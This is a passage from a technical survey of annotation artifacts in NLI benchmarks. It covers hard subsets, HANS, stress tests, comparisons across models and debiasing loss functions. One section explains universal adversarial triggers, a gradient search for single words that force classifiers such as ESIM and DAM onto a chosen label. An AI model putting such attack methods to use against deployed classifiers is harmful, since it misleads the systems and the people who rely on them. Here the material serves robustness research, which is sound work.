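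It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the better models depend less on cues. The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard items narrows from 38 points for InferSent to 23 for RoBERTa. But the ratio of the Hard error rate to the Easy one rises from 15 for InferSent (41.1% against 2.8%) to 22 for RoBERTa (24.2% against 1.1%). The gap may be narrower only because RoBERTa is more accurate overall.

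### What else could explain the gap

The fastText classifier scores zero on its Hard set because the set contains only items it mislabelled. A model that followed the same cues would also score close to zero, and random guessing would score about 33%. DAM scored 69.4%, so it must be using the premise on a large share of these items. A little of that score could still come from cues that fastText missed. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only InferSent encoder got 69.0% on SNLI, two points more than fastText, so it labelled at least 6% of fastText's Hard items correctly.

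Hard items may also be more difficult, or worse labelled, for reasons unrelated to the model's use of cues. In the toilet seat item, for example, "bare-chested" normally means that the man has no shirt on, whether or not he has chest hair, so neutral looks like a better label than entailment. A model that answered "neutral" would be marked wrong for a defensible reading.

Wrong labels should be concentrated in the Hard subset. Suppose that 5% of the SNLI test labels are wrong and that the wording of each of those hypotheses still suggests the right label. A classifier with 67% accuracy would pick the right label for about two thirds of them and each of the other labels for about a sixth, so five sixths of the mislabelled items would count as Hard. About 13% of the Hard labels would then be wrong, compared with about 1% of the Easy ones, and a perfect model would score more than 11 points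 lower on Hard than on Easy. The 5% is only an assumption, but the example shows that the "unbiased" gap need not be close to zero, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it should be.

Noise cannot explain all of the errors, though. Liu and colleagues also ran their models on the classifier-hard set, where RoBERTa scored 82.7% and their DAM scored 72.0%, so at least 10.7 points of DAM's errors there were avoidable.

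Three further points affect how to read scores on these subsets, including the scores of debiased models.

- A Hard set can have cues of its own. Gururangan and colleagues note that once the contradictions containing "no" are gone, "no" appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. A model that learned to answer *against* the usual cue could therefore gain on Hard items without reading the premise any better.
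- The pattern-hard set is small. With 371 items and an accuracy near 74%, the standard error is 2.3 points, so a change of one or two points in a single run means little.
- Some studies test on the classifier-hard set, which comes from SNLI, after training on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues did so in their comparison of debiasing methods, where BERT scored 72.2% on it and 73.9% on the pattern-hard set. BERT trained on SNLI had scored 80.3% on the classifier-hard set, so part of the lower figure probably comes from the change of corpus.

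The evidence is also incomplete because accuracy doesn't measure which wrong labels a model predicts. If cues cause the errors on Hard items, those labels should be the ones the cues point to.

### Adding a cue to the hypothesis

A more direct test is to add a cue to an item and see which label the model's answer shifts towards. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a *universal trigger*, a short string that pushes a model towards a chosen label when placed in front of any input. Unlike TextFooler, which edits each item separately, their procedure searches once and adds the same string to every input.

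For SNLI, the trigger was a single word at the start of the hypothesis. The search begins with "the" in that position and computes the gradient of the loss for the target label with respect to the word's vector, averaged over a batch of items. It then ranks every word in the vocabulary by how much a swap should lower that loss, using a linear approximation:

estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · ∇L

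Here e is the vector of the current word, e′ is the vector of a possible replacement and ∇L is the average gradient. The search tries the 40 most promising candidates on the batch, keeps the best and repeats. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of DAM and ESIM and ran the search on the development set. They then measured test-set accuracy for both models and for a third model not used in the search, a DAM with ELMo word vectors, which vary with the surrounding sentence.

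| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DAM | DAM with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Entailment | "championship" | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | None | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | "nobody" | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Neutral | "sleeping" | 6.1% | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Contradiction | None | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
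| Contradiction | "joyously" | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

The answers moved in the direction the word statistics predict. With "nobody" in front, DAM labelled 99.4% of the entailed items "contradiction", and with "sad" it labelled 94.2% of them "neutral". Most of the words the search found are also among those with the highest PMI for the target label. "Nobody" ranks first for contradiction, and "sleeping" and "joyously" are both above the 99th percentile for their labels. There are exceptions, such as "adoptive", which worked as a trigger for neutral but is only at the 27th percentile.

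Wallace and colleagues also picked words with a high PMI for contradiction, without any search, and added them to entailed items. DAM's accuracy on those items fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked".

This evidence is hard to interpret because the added word may change the correct answer. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) prints one edited hypothesis as "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor". This is ungrammatical, but a reader trying to interpret it might well take it as a denial. A premise entails a hypothesis only if it supports everything in the hypothesis, so almost any new content word gives a model a fair reason to drop the entailment label. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the attack on SNLI and included a few hand-picked words. "Except" cut accuracy on entailed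 items from 91% to 5%, and "spaghetti" cut it to 20%. The near-zero entailment scores therefore overstate the effect of a word's association with a label.

The neutral items are better evidence, because adding an unsupported detail to a neutral hypothesis should normally leave it neutral. Adding "sleeping" nevertheless made DAM label 84% of these items "contradiction". In the rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues, adding "cat" reduced accuracy on neutral items from 88% to 0.5%. "Cat" has no negative meaning and is linked to contradiction only through the workers' habits. Adding "because", a word typical of neutral hypotheses, raised accuracy on the same items to 96%.

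Accuracy on contradictions fell much less in the original experiment, with average losses of 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap for each pair. This would explain why triggers rarely turn contradictions into entailments. Contradictions are still vulnerable, because a trigger can make a model label them neutral. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that triggers chosen to read naturally reduced ESIM's accuracy on contradictions to 26.8%, and that a baseline attack reduced it to 23.0%.

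These experiments show that a cue can override the premise in models of that generation, at least when researchers insert it artificially. They don't measure how often cues decide the answer for ordinary, grammatical hypotheses, which requires leaving the hypothesis unchanged.

### Changing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. They started with SNLI test items that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple classifier using short word sequences from both sentences had labelled correctly, and that therefore probably contained cues. In one item, the premise is that a little girl in a green field is walking an ox, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert. The original label is contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment, but the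 hypothesis and its cues are unchanged.

One of the two researchers edited 50 items for each of the six possible label changes, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answer. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, with 91% accuracy on the normal test set, then scored as follows on the edited items.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
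|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. The simple word-sequence classifier got only 16%, so the edits did not introduce a simple new cue. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 items from a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and RoBERTa answered about 75% correctly. They conclude that models trained on data full of artifacts still learn to use the context, and that a high hypothesis-only score should count as a warning, not as proof.

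They describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% on neutral items turned into entailments. There were only 50 such items, but the shortfall is far too large to be chance. One would also expect cues to hurt accuracy here, because the premise has been rewritten to supply the detail that made the hypothesis neutral, while the hypothesis's wording still resembles thousands of neutral training items.

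Srikanth and Rudinger's results are similar to the findings on Hard subsets, although the title of their paper seems to contradict those findings. RoBERTa scored 73% on their edited SNLI items and 76% on the SNLI items whose patterns suggest the wrong label. Srikanth and Rudinger compare their figure with the accuracy expected from a model that ignores the premise, which is close to zero. Gururangan and colleagues compare accuracy on Hard items with accuracy on Easy items, which is above 90%. Both comparisons are sound. The models use the premise on most items, but they make many more mistakes when the hypothesis suggests the wrong label.

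Elazar and colleagues ran a larger test that needs no hand editing. They took each item that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, replaced its premise with a random one from the same dataset, and counted how often the prediction changed. A random premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the right label for the new pair is almost always neutral. They checked 50 of the new MultiNLI pairs by hand, and the original prediction was wrong for all of them.

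When the premise was replaced with one about something else, twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed between 46.9% and 81.8% of their entailment and contradiction predictions. The smaller RoBERTa changed 73.4%, so it kept more than a quarter of them. On RTE, an older and smaller inference dataset with only two labels, the models that had learned the task changed 97% to 100%. Hypothesis-only models beat the majority label by about 26 points on MultiNLI but only about 10 on RTE, which is consistent with the idea that models rely more on hypothesis-only cues when the training data contain more of them. This pattern did not extend to reading comprehension, where models given only part of the input scored very well, but models trained on all of it still changed more than 95% of their answers.

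Some of the unchanged MultiNLI predictions may have a cause other than hypothesis-only cues. Workers wrote every MultiNLI hypothesis for its own premise, so a model trained on the corpus has hardly ever seen two unrelated sentences and might label them a contradiction just because they are unrelated. The measure counts unchanged contradictions the same as unchanged entailments, which are much harder to explain this way. Elazar and colleagues could not use SNLI because, when they paired its captions at random, neutral was the right label in only 70% of the 50 cases they checked. Two captions about "a man" or "a person" often conflict if the reader assumes they describe the same one.

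### What a hypothesis-only model cannot detect

A model can use the premise without drawing an inference from it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two artificial versions of SNLI to show that a dataset can pass a hypothesis-only test and still be trivial to solve with a shortcut.

In the first, they made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, while a model given both sentences can get the label from the premise.

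A premise-only model would expose that trick, so the second version splits the answer between the two sentences. Feng and colleagues put a code word (A, C or E) in the premise and another (B, D or F) in the hypothesis:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
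| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so neither code word predicts the label by itself. The pair determines the label, so a model could score 100% by memorising nine combinations.

Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a real dataset, SNLI. They gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%. This 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors.

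In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, and the training items with the most similar representations were entailments about crying boys. With "camera" added, the most similar training items were contradictions that paired a premise about a child smiling at a camera with a hypothesis about a child crying. The model then correctly predicted contradiction, although it had no information about what the boy in the premise was doing.

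Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a human reader. That is a little strong, since people tend to smile at cameras and a reader could guess from that, but such a guess is not an inference from the premise. The full premise raised BERT's accuracy to 88.3%, 18.2 points higher than with the hypothesis alone, so adding one noun produced about a quarter of that gain. Some of the accuracy on Hard items that seems to come from reading the premise may instead come from pairings like this.

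## Adversarial tests for other weaknesses

A model that stops relying on the wording of the hypothesis may switch to a different shortcut. Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) saw something like this in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* when they trained ESIM against one kind of error at a time. They built one set of adversarial items by swapping the subject and object of an SNLI caption, which usually produces a contradiction, and another by attaching the same adjective to different nouns in the two sentences, which usually makes the pair neutral. ESIM trained on ordinary SNLI labelled most of these items "entailment" and got only 2.1% of the swapped items and 4.8% of the adjective items right.

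Nie and colleagues then added 20,000 swapped items to each pass through the training data. Accuracy on new swapped items rose to 99.1%, but accuracy on the adjective items rose only to 6.5%, and ESIM now labelled 26.9% of them "contradiction", up from 9.6%. Training on the adjective items instead raised accuracy on them to 99.6%, but accuracy on the swapped items fell to 1.0%. In both cases, some of the wrong answers on the other set changed from "entailment" to the label of the added items. A high score on one adversarial set is therefore weak evidence of general robustness, and a defence against hypothesis-only cues needs testing on other shortcuts too.

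### Word overlap and word order

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for three heuristics that a model might use when the premise and hypothesis share words.

| Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
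| A premise entails any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A premise entails any complete part of its parse tree (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

MultiNLI gives a model little reason to drop these assumptions. Its training set contains 2,158 examples that support the first assumption and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

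HANS contains 1,000 items from each of 30 templates. For each assumption, five templates produce entailments and five produce non-entailments. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it sounds absurd. The hypotheses are mostly short affirmative sentences without the usual cue words, such as "nobody", so removing a model's reliance on those words should not directly improve its HANS score.

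BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI and at least 95% on each group of HANS entailments. On the non-entailments, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, while DAM and ESIM scored between 1% and 3% on each group. ESIM processes words in sequence, so it could have used word order, but there is little sign that it did.

People find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they don't make the same errors as the models. Three linguists averaged 97%, and crowd workers averaged 76%, excluding the 105 of 200 participants who failed simple control questions. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), whereas the models nearly always answered "entailment".

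When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, so it could learn the distinctions, though it did not always learn them in a general form. In one experiment, they left out entailed passives (such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors") from the added items but kept the non-entailed ones. BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

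HANS uses artificial sentences and a limited set of constructions. To test the use of sentence structure more broadly, Nie and colleagues selected ordinary SNLI and MultiNLI items on which individual words are misleading. They trained a simple classifier on the content words of each sentence and on pairs of words, one from the premise and one from the hypothesis. They then gave each test item a *lexically misleading score*, the highest probability that this classifier assigns to any wrong label:

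LMS(x, c\*) = max p(c | x), over all labels c other than the correct label c\*

The compositionality-sensitivity set contains the items with a score of at least 0.7. One of them depends on recognising that "not standing" and "sitting" describe the same state, although the word "not" and the pairing of "sitting" with "standing" both suggest a contradiction.

ESIM's accuracy fell from 76.2% on the whole matched MultiNLI development set to 48.3% on these misleading items, while estimated human accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 86.5%. A version of ESIM trained on sentences with shuffled words scored 73.7% on the whole set, so ordinary test accuracy barely depended on word order. It scored 41.1% on the misleading items.

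This set partly overlaps with the Hard subsets of the previous section. The classifier sees the words of the hypothesis, so an item can count as misleading because of a hypothesis-only cue. A debiased model could improve on such items without getting better at sentence structure. Label errors may also matter, especially in SNLI, where estimated human accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.8%.

### One changed word, or two swapped sentences

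A model can also have trouble with the meanings of single words. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in a premise from the SNLI training set. For "The man is holding a saxophone", one hypothesis is "The man is holding an electric guitar". This counts as a contradiction under SNLI's assumption that the premise mentions everything important about the scene. A model that relies on word overlap or treats related words as interchangeable will tend to predict entailment.

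Every replacement word occurs in the SNLI training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain the failures here. DAM's accuracy fell from 84.7% on the SNLI test set to 51.9% on the new items, and ESIM's fell from 87.9% to 65.6%. People did better on the new items than on SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

ESIM seems to have learned many word pairs one at a time. Its accuracy was 40.2% on pairs that had never appeared with one word in each sentence of a training contradiction, 70.6% on pairs that had appeared this way one to four times, and 91.4% on pairs that had done so five to nine times. DAM, whose word vectors stay fixed during training, did worst when the two words had very similar vectors. It got only 2.1% of the ordinal-number items right.

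The test is seriously flawed as a measure of improvement because 7,164 of its 8,193 items are contradictions. Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any model Glockner and colleagues tested, including KIM (83.5%), a version of ESIM with access to a dictionary of word relations. Without a breakdown by label, a higher score could just mean that a model predicts contradiction more often. Glockner and colleagues recommend the set only as a supplement to the ordinary test set.

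*What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (Wang, Sun and Xing, 2018) tests models by swapping the premise and hypothesis without changing either sentence. A contradiction should remain a contradiction after the swap, because contradiction holds in both directions. An entailment usually should not remain an entailment. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" entails "The man is holding an instrument", but the reverse is not true.

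Wang and colleagues also expect neutral pairs to stay neutral when the premise and hypothesis are swapped, although they accept that some may not. In an example from Glockner and colleagues, the hypothesis "A couple drinking champagne" is neutral given the premise "A couple drinking wine", because the wine may be of another kind. Swapping the two sentences changes the label to entailment, because champagne is a wine.

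The test is clearest for contradictions. After the swap, InferSent's accuracy on them fell from 85.9% to 68.2%, and ESIM's fell from 86.1% to 70.1%. The new hypothesis is the original premise, which nobody wrote to fit a label, so the usual cues are no longer in the hypothesis, where the model learned to find them. The swap therefore partly tests hypothesis-only cues, although the unusual lengths of the swapped sentences may also cause errors.

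For entailments, lower agreement with the original label after the swap is a good sign. One model trained to respect logical rules agreed with the original entailment labels 85.4% of the time before the swap and 86.0% after it, so it was apparently treating entailment as if it worked in both directions.

### Adding words that change nothing

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 errors by a strong MultiNLI model. They attributed 29 to word overlap, 13 to negation, and smaller numbers to antonyms, length and other causes. They then built *stress tests* that reproduce these difficulties on a large scale. Three of the tests add a statement that is always true, which should not change the label.

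All the examples below except the spelling one start from the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent".

| Test | Edit | Habit that causes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Rejecting entailment when the hypothesis contains words not in the premise |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Taking "not" as a sign of contradiction |
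| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | Losing the relevant part of a long premise |
| Spelling | Misspell a word, for instance "teh" for "the" | Depending on exact word forms |

The negation test is another test of hypothesis-only cues, since it adds "not", a word typical of contradictions, to the hypothesis. But it also adds a strange clause, and the word overlap test measures the effect of a similar clause without "not". The strongest ordinary model scored 74.2% on unedited matched items, 47.2% with "and true is true" (word overlap) and 39.5% with "and false is not true" (negation). Across the six models, accuracy was 3 to 10 points lower with the negation clause than with the word overlap clause. Most of the drop on the negation test therefore seems to come from the strange clause rather than the word "not", and a model could recover much of it by learning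 to ignore odd endings.

Annotators agreed with the intended labels on 91% of a sample from the overlap test and 85% of a sample from the length test, which gives some reassurance that the labels are correct. Naik and colleagues describe this agreement as similar to that on ordinary MultiNLI.

A low score on a stress test can mean either that a model cannot handle the construction or that it saw too few examples of it in training. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* describes how to separate these explanations by training the model on part of the stress test and testing it on the rest. The HANS experiment above, which was similar, suggested that the training data explained BERT's low score.

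### Ten models on the same tests

Liu and colleagues used ten test sets in their comparison of debiasing methods, introduced in the first section: the classifier-hard and pattern-hard sets, HANS, compositionality-sensitivity, lexical inference, the swap test and four stress tests. They first trained ten models on MultiNLI without debiasing.

Every model chooses among three labels, but three of the test sets have only two. The scoring rules differ as follows.

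- In HANS, the labels are entailment and non-entailment, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.
- In the swap test, the labels are contradiction and non-contradiction, so "entailment" and "neutral" both count as non-contradiction. This avoids the problem with wine and champagne.
- In the lexical inference test, the labels are entailment and contradiction, with no conversion, so "neutral" is always wrong.

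HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label, "non-entailment", because the two are often hard to tell apart. For example, if a judge helped an actor, the actor may have helped the judge too, which makes the label neutral, but the sentence suggests otherwise, which points to contradiction. McCoy and colleagues take a model's most probable label and convert it to "non-entailment" if it is neutral or contradiction. If a model assigns 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction, this rule gives "entailment", whereas adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities would give "non-entailment". They found that the choice made little difference, because models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label.

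The table gives accuracies in per cent. XLNet is a pretrained encoder like BERT, and "stress" combines the four stress tests.

| Model | MultiNLI | Average | HANS | Compositionality | Swap | Lexical | Stress | Classifier-hard | Pattern-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 70.5 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 33.5 | 70.5 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 55.3 |
| InferSent with ELMo | 72.5 | 52.8 | 55.2 | 42.1 | 72.4 | 38.5 | 52.7 | 48.6 | 59.8 |
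| DAM | 70.3 | 55.0 | 50.2 | 35.7 | 74.3 | 62.7 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 60.1 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 79.6 | 63.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 66.3 |
| BERT base | 83.5 | 72.4 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 63.5 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| BERT large | 85.7 | 75.7 | 70.4 | 70.6 | 83.8 | 87.9 | 67.3 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| XLNet base | 86.6 | 75.9 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 68.5 | 73.1 | 77.9 |
| XLNet large | 89.3 | 81.3 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 72.4 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
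| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 77.8 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 85.3 | 89.6 | 66.4 | 76.6 | 80.9 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.9 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 88.6 | 92.4 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 79.2 |

The average rises from 51.7% for InferSent to 72.4% for BERT base and 81.5% for RoBERTa large. Better pretrained models improved on all the shortcuts together, without any method aimed at a particular one. These models are from 2019 or earlier, so the scores are a baseline for debiasing work of that period, not a guide to what current models can do.

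The average is hard to interpret on its own because a constant answer would score differently on each test. Always answering "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so ESIM's 49.8% is no better than that. Always answering "not a contradiction" would score about 67% on the swap test, only a few points below InferSent. The lexical test combines the set from Glockner and colleagues with antonym items from the stress tests. Judging by the sizes of the two sources, about nine tenths of its items are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would score higher than BERT base's 85.6%.

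### What the correlations can show

Liu and colleagues also calculated how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate, using three training runs of each model. They report that HANS scores correlate more with scores on the compositionality-sensitivity and swap tests than with scores on the other sets, and only weakly with lexical inference scores. They suggest that HANS and these two tests belong together because all three concern relations between sentences in natural text. That description does not fit HANS well, since its sentences come from templates.

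The order also changes when the correlations are calculated from the ten rows of the table, with only lexical inference keeping its position, which is last. HANS then has a correlation of 0.98 with the combined stress score, 0.94 with the classifier-hard set, 0.92 with compositionality-sensitivity, 0.89 with the swap test and 0.84 with lexical inference.

All of these correlations are high mainly because some models are better at everything. Scores on HANS correlate just as strongly with ordinary MultiNLI accuracy (0.94). Holding MultiNLI accuracy constant reduces the correlation between HANS and the classifier-hard set from 0.94 to about 0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only ten models. The 30 runs provide less evidence than their number suggests, because three runs of the same model, such as RoBERTa, are not independent, and several of the ten models are closely related.

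Correlations like these could show that two tests rank existing models similarly, but finding out whether fixing one weakness will fix another requires changing a model and testing it again. When Nie and colleagues did that with ESIM, reducing one kind of word-order error left the other kind almost unchanged or made it slightly worse.

### The same model, trained again

A HANS score also depends heavily on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT base on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

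All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the matched development set, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of its items on average. Their HANS scores on non-entailments varied much more.

| Non-entailed HANS items | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
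| Passive premise | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| Subsequence, all types | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Constituent, all types | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

A development set collected the same way as the training data would not have shown which of these models could tell "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor".

This makes debiasing methods hard to compare. With a standard deviation of 12 points, two runs of the same method will often differ by 17 points on the overlap items. The overall HANS score is steadier because half the items are entailments, on which every run did well. Judging from the figures, its standard deviation is roughly 2 to 3 points, so a gain of that size from a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

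However, chance does not explain every difference between studies. The average overall score in the 100 runs works out at about 57%, while Liu and colleagues report 63.8% for the same model. Their figure is the median of three runs, so the 7-point gap is unlikely to be luck alone. Other details of training probably matter too.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small accidents decide which one the model reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that runs that use syntax and do well on HANS's overlap items lie in a different basin of the loss landscape (a distinct region of good solutions) from runs that rely on shared words and fail. Low loss on MultiNLI does not favour either region.

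### Search attacks

None of Liu and colleagues' ten tests is a search attack, so a high average on them would not show that a model can withstand one. TextFooler, a search attack that substitutes synonyms, reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI far below BERT's scores on most of these fixed tests.

TextFooler also tests for a different error from the lexical inference test, although both replace words. Glockner and colleagues mostly chose replacements that should make the answer a contradiction, such as a guitar for a saxophone, so a model fails if it treats the two words as equivalent. TextFooler's replacements should leave the answer unchanged, and the error is to treat them as different from the original words.

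A defence against one could therefore make the other worse. Training that pulls the vectors of related words closer together may make a model less sensitive to synonym substitutions, but also less able to distinguish a saxophone from a guitar. A model that relies on word overlap could fail on both, since it may accept the guitar because every other word matches and reject a harmless synonym because that word does not.

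## Training against a bias-only model

One way to stop a model relying on a cue is to build a second model that can use nothing else. Its output shows which training examples the cue already solves, so the loss can give those examples less influence. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train a *bias-only model* on the training set, giving it only the cue. For hypothesis-only cues, its input is the hypothesis. For the shortcuts that HANS tests, its input is a few features of word overlap, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.
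2. Freeze the bias-only model and train the *main model* on both sentences, with a loss that depends on the bias-only model's output.
3. Discard the bias-only model and test the main model alone.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the main model and the bias-only model at the same time. They stop the bias-only model's own loss from changing any part the two models share, such as a sentence encoder, because the main model would otherwise pick up the cue through that part.

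### The loss functions

Let p be the main model's probabilities for the three labels, b the bias-only model's probabilities, and y the correct label. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. The simplest change is *reweighting*, which multiplies this loss by the probability that the bias-only model gives to the wrong labels:

loss = −(1 − b_y) log p_y

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' *debiased focal loss* raises the weight to a power γ:

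loss = −(1 − b_y)^γ log p_y

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives reweighting. They use γ = 2, which further reduces the influence of easy examples.

*Product of experts* multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label, rescales the products so that they sum to 1, and applies the ordinary loss to the result:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), loss = −log p̂_y

Clark and colleagues justify this with a short derivation. If the cue and the rest of the example are independent once the label is known, then

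p(label | example) ∝ p(label | cue) × p(label | rest) / p(label)

The bias-only model supplies the first factor, and the last drops out because it is the same for every label in a balanced corpus. For the product to fit the training data, the main model must therefore supply the middle factor, which does not depend on the cue.

In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) add the two models' raw scores before the softmax, so that the main model learns whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained. Adding the scores multiplies the models' probabilities, so with a cross-entropy loss this method, called *residual fitting*, is equivalent to product of experts. Mathew's 2026 paper on dataset artifacts still uses residual fitting.

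The independence assumption is often false, and Clark and colleagues offer a variant for such cases, the *learned-mixin*:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

Here g(x) is a number, never negative, that the main model computes for each example. At 1 it gives product of experts, and at 0 it switches the bias-only model off. This freedom creates a loophole, because the main model can learn the cue itself and set g(x) to 0 everywhere. Clark and colleagues close it by adding an entropy term to the loss:

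R = λ H(softmax(g(x) log b))

When g(x) = 0, the scaled bias-only output is uniform and its entropy H is highest, so the entropy term pushes g(x) up. The weight λ has to be chosen by hand.

*Confidence regularisation*, from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, changes the target instead of the weight. They first train a "teacher", a copy of the main model, in the ordinary way. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities t according to how well the bias-only model does on the example, and train the main model to match the flattened version s:

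s_j = t_j^(1 − b_y) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − b_y), loss = −Σ_j s_j log p_j

If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and the target is close to uniform. If it gives the correct label a probability close to 0, the teacher's output stays almost unchanged.

### One cue, worked through

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody" and the bias-only model assigns probabilities of 0.05 to entailment, 0.05 to neutral and 0.90 to contradiction. The main model is untrained and assigns each label a probability of one third. The losses are as follows.

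| Method | Loss if the label is contradiction | Loss if the label is entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Reweighting | 0.11 (weight 0.10) | 1.04 (weight 0.95) |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.01 (weight 0.01) | 0.99 (weight 0.90) |
| Product of experts | 0.11 | 3.00 |

All three methods nearly ignore the contradiction. Only product of experts raises the loss on the entailment above its ordinary value, and the gradients show why that matters. The gradient with respect to the main model's score for a label is the final probability of that label, minus 1 if the label is correct. For reweighting, the example's weight multiplies the result. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, which gives these pushes:

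| Correct label | Method | Entailment score | Neutral score | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Ordinary | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| Contradiction | Reweighting | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| Contradiction | Product of experts | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Entailment | Ordinary | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Entailment | Reweighting | +0.63 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Entailment | Product of experts | +0.95 | −0.05 | −0.90 |

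On the entailed item, reweighting lowers the neutral and contradiction scores equally. Product of experts lowers almost only the contradiction score, so it counters the specific mistake that the cue makes likely.

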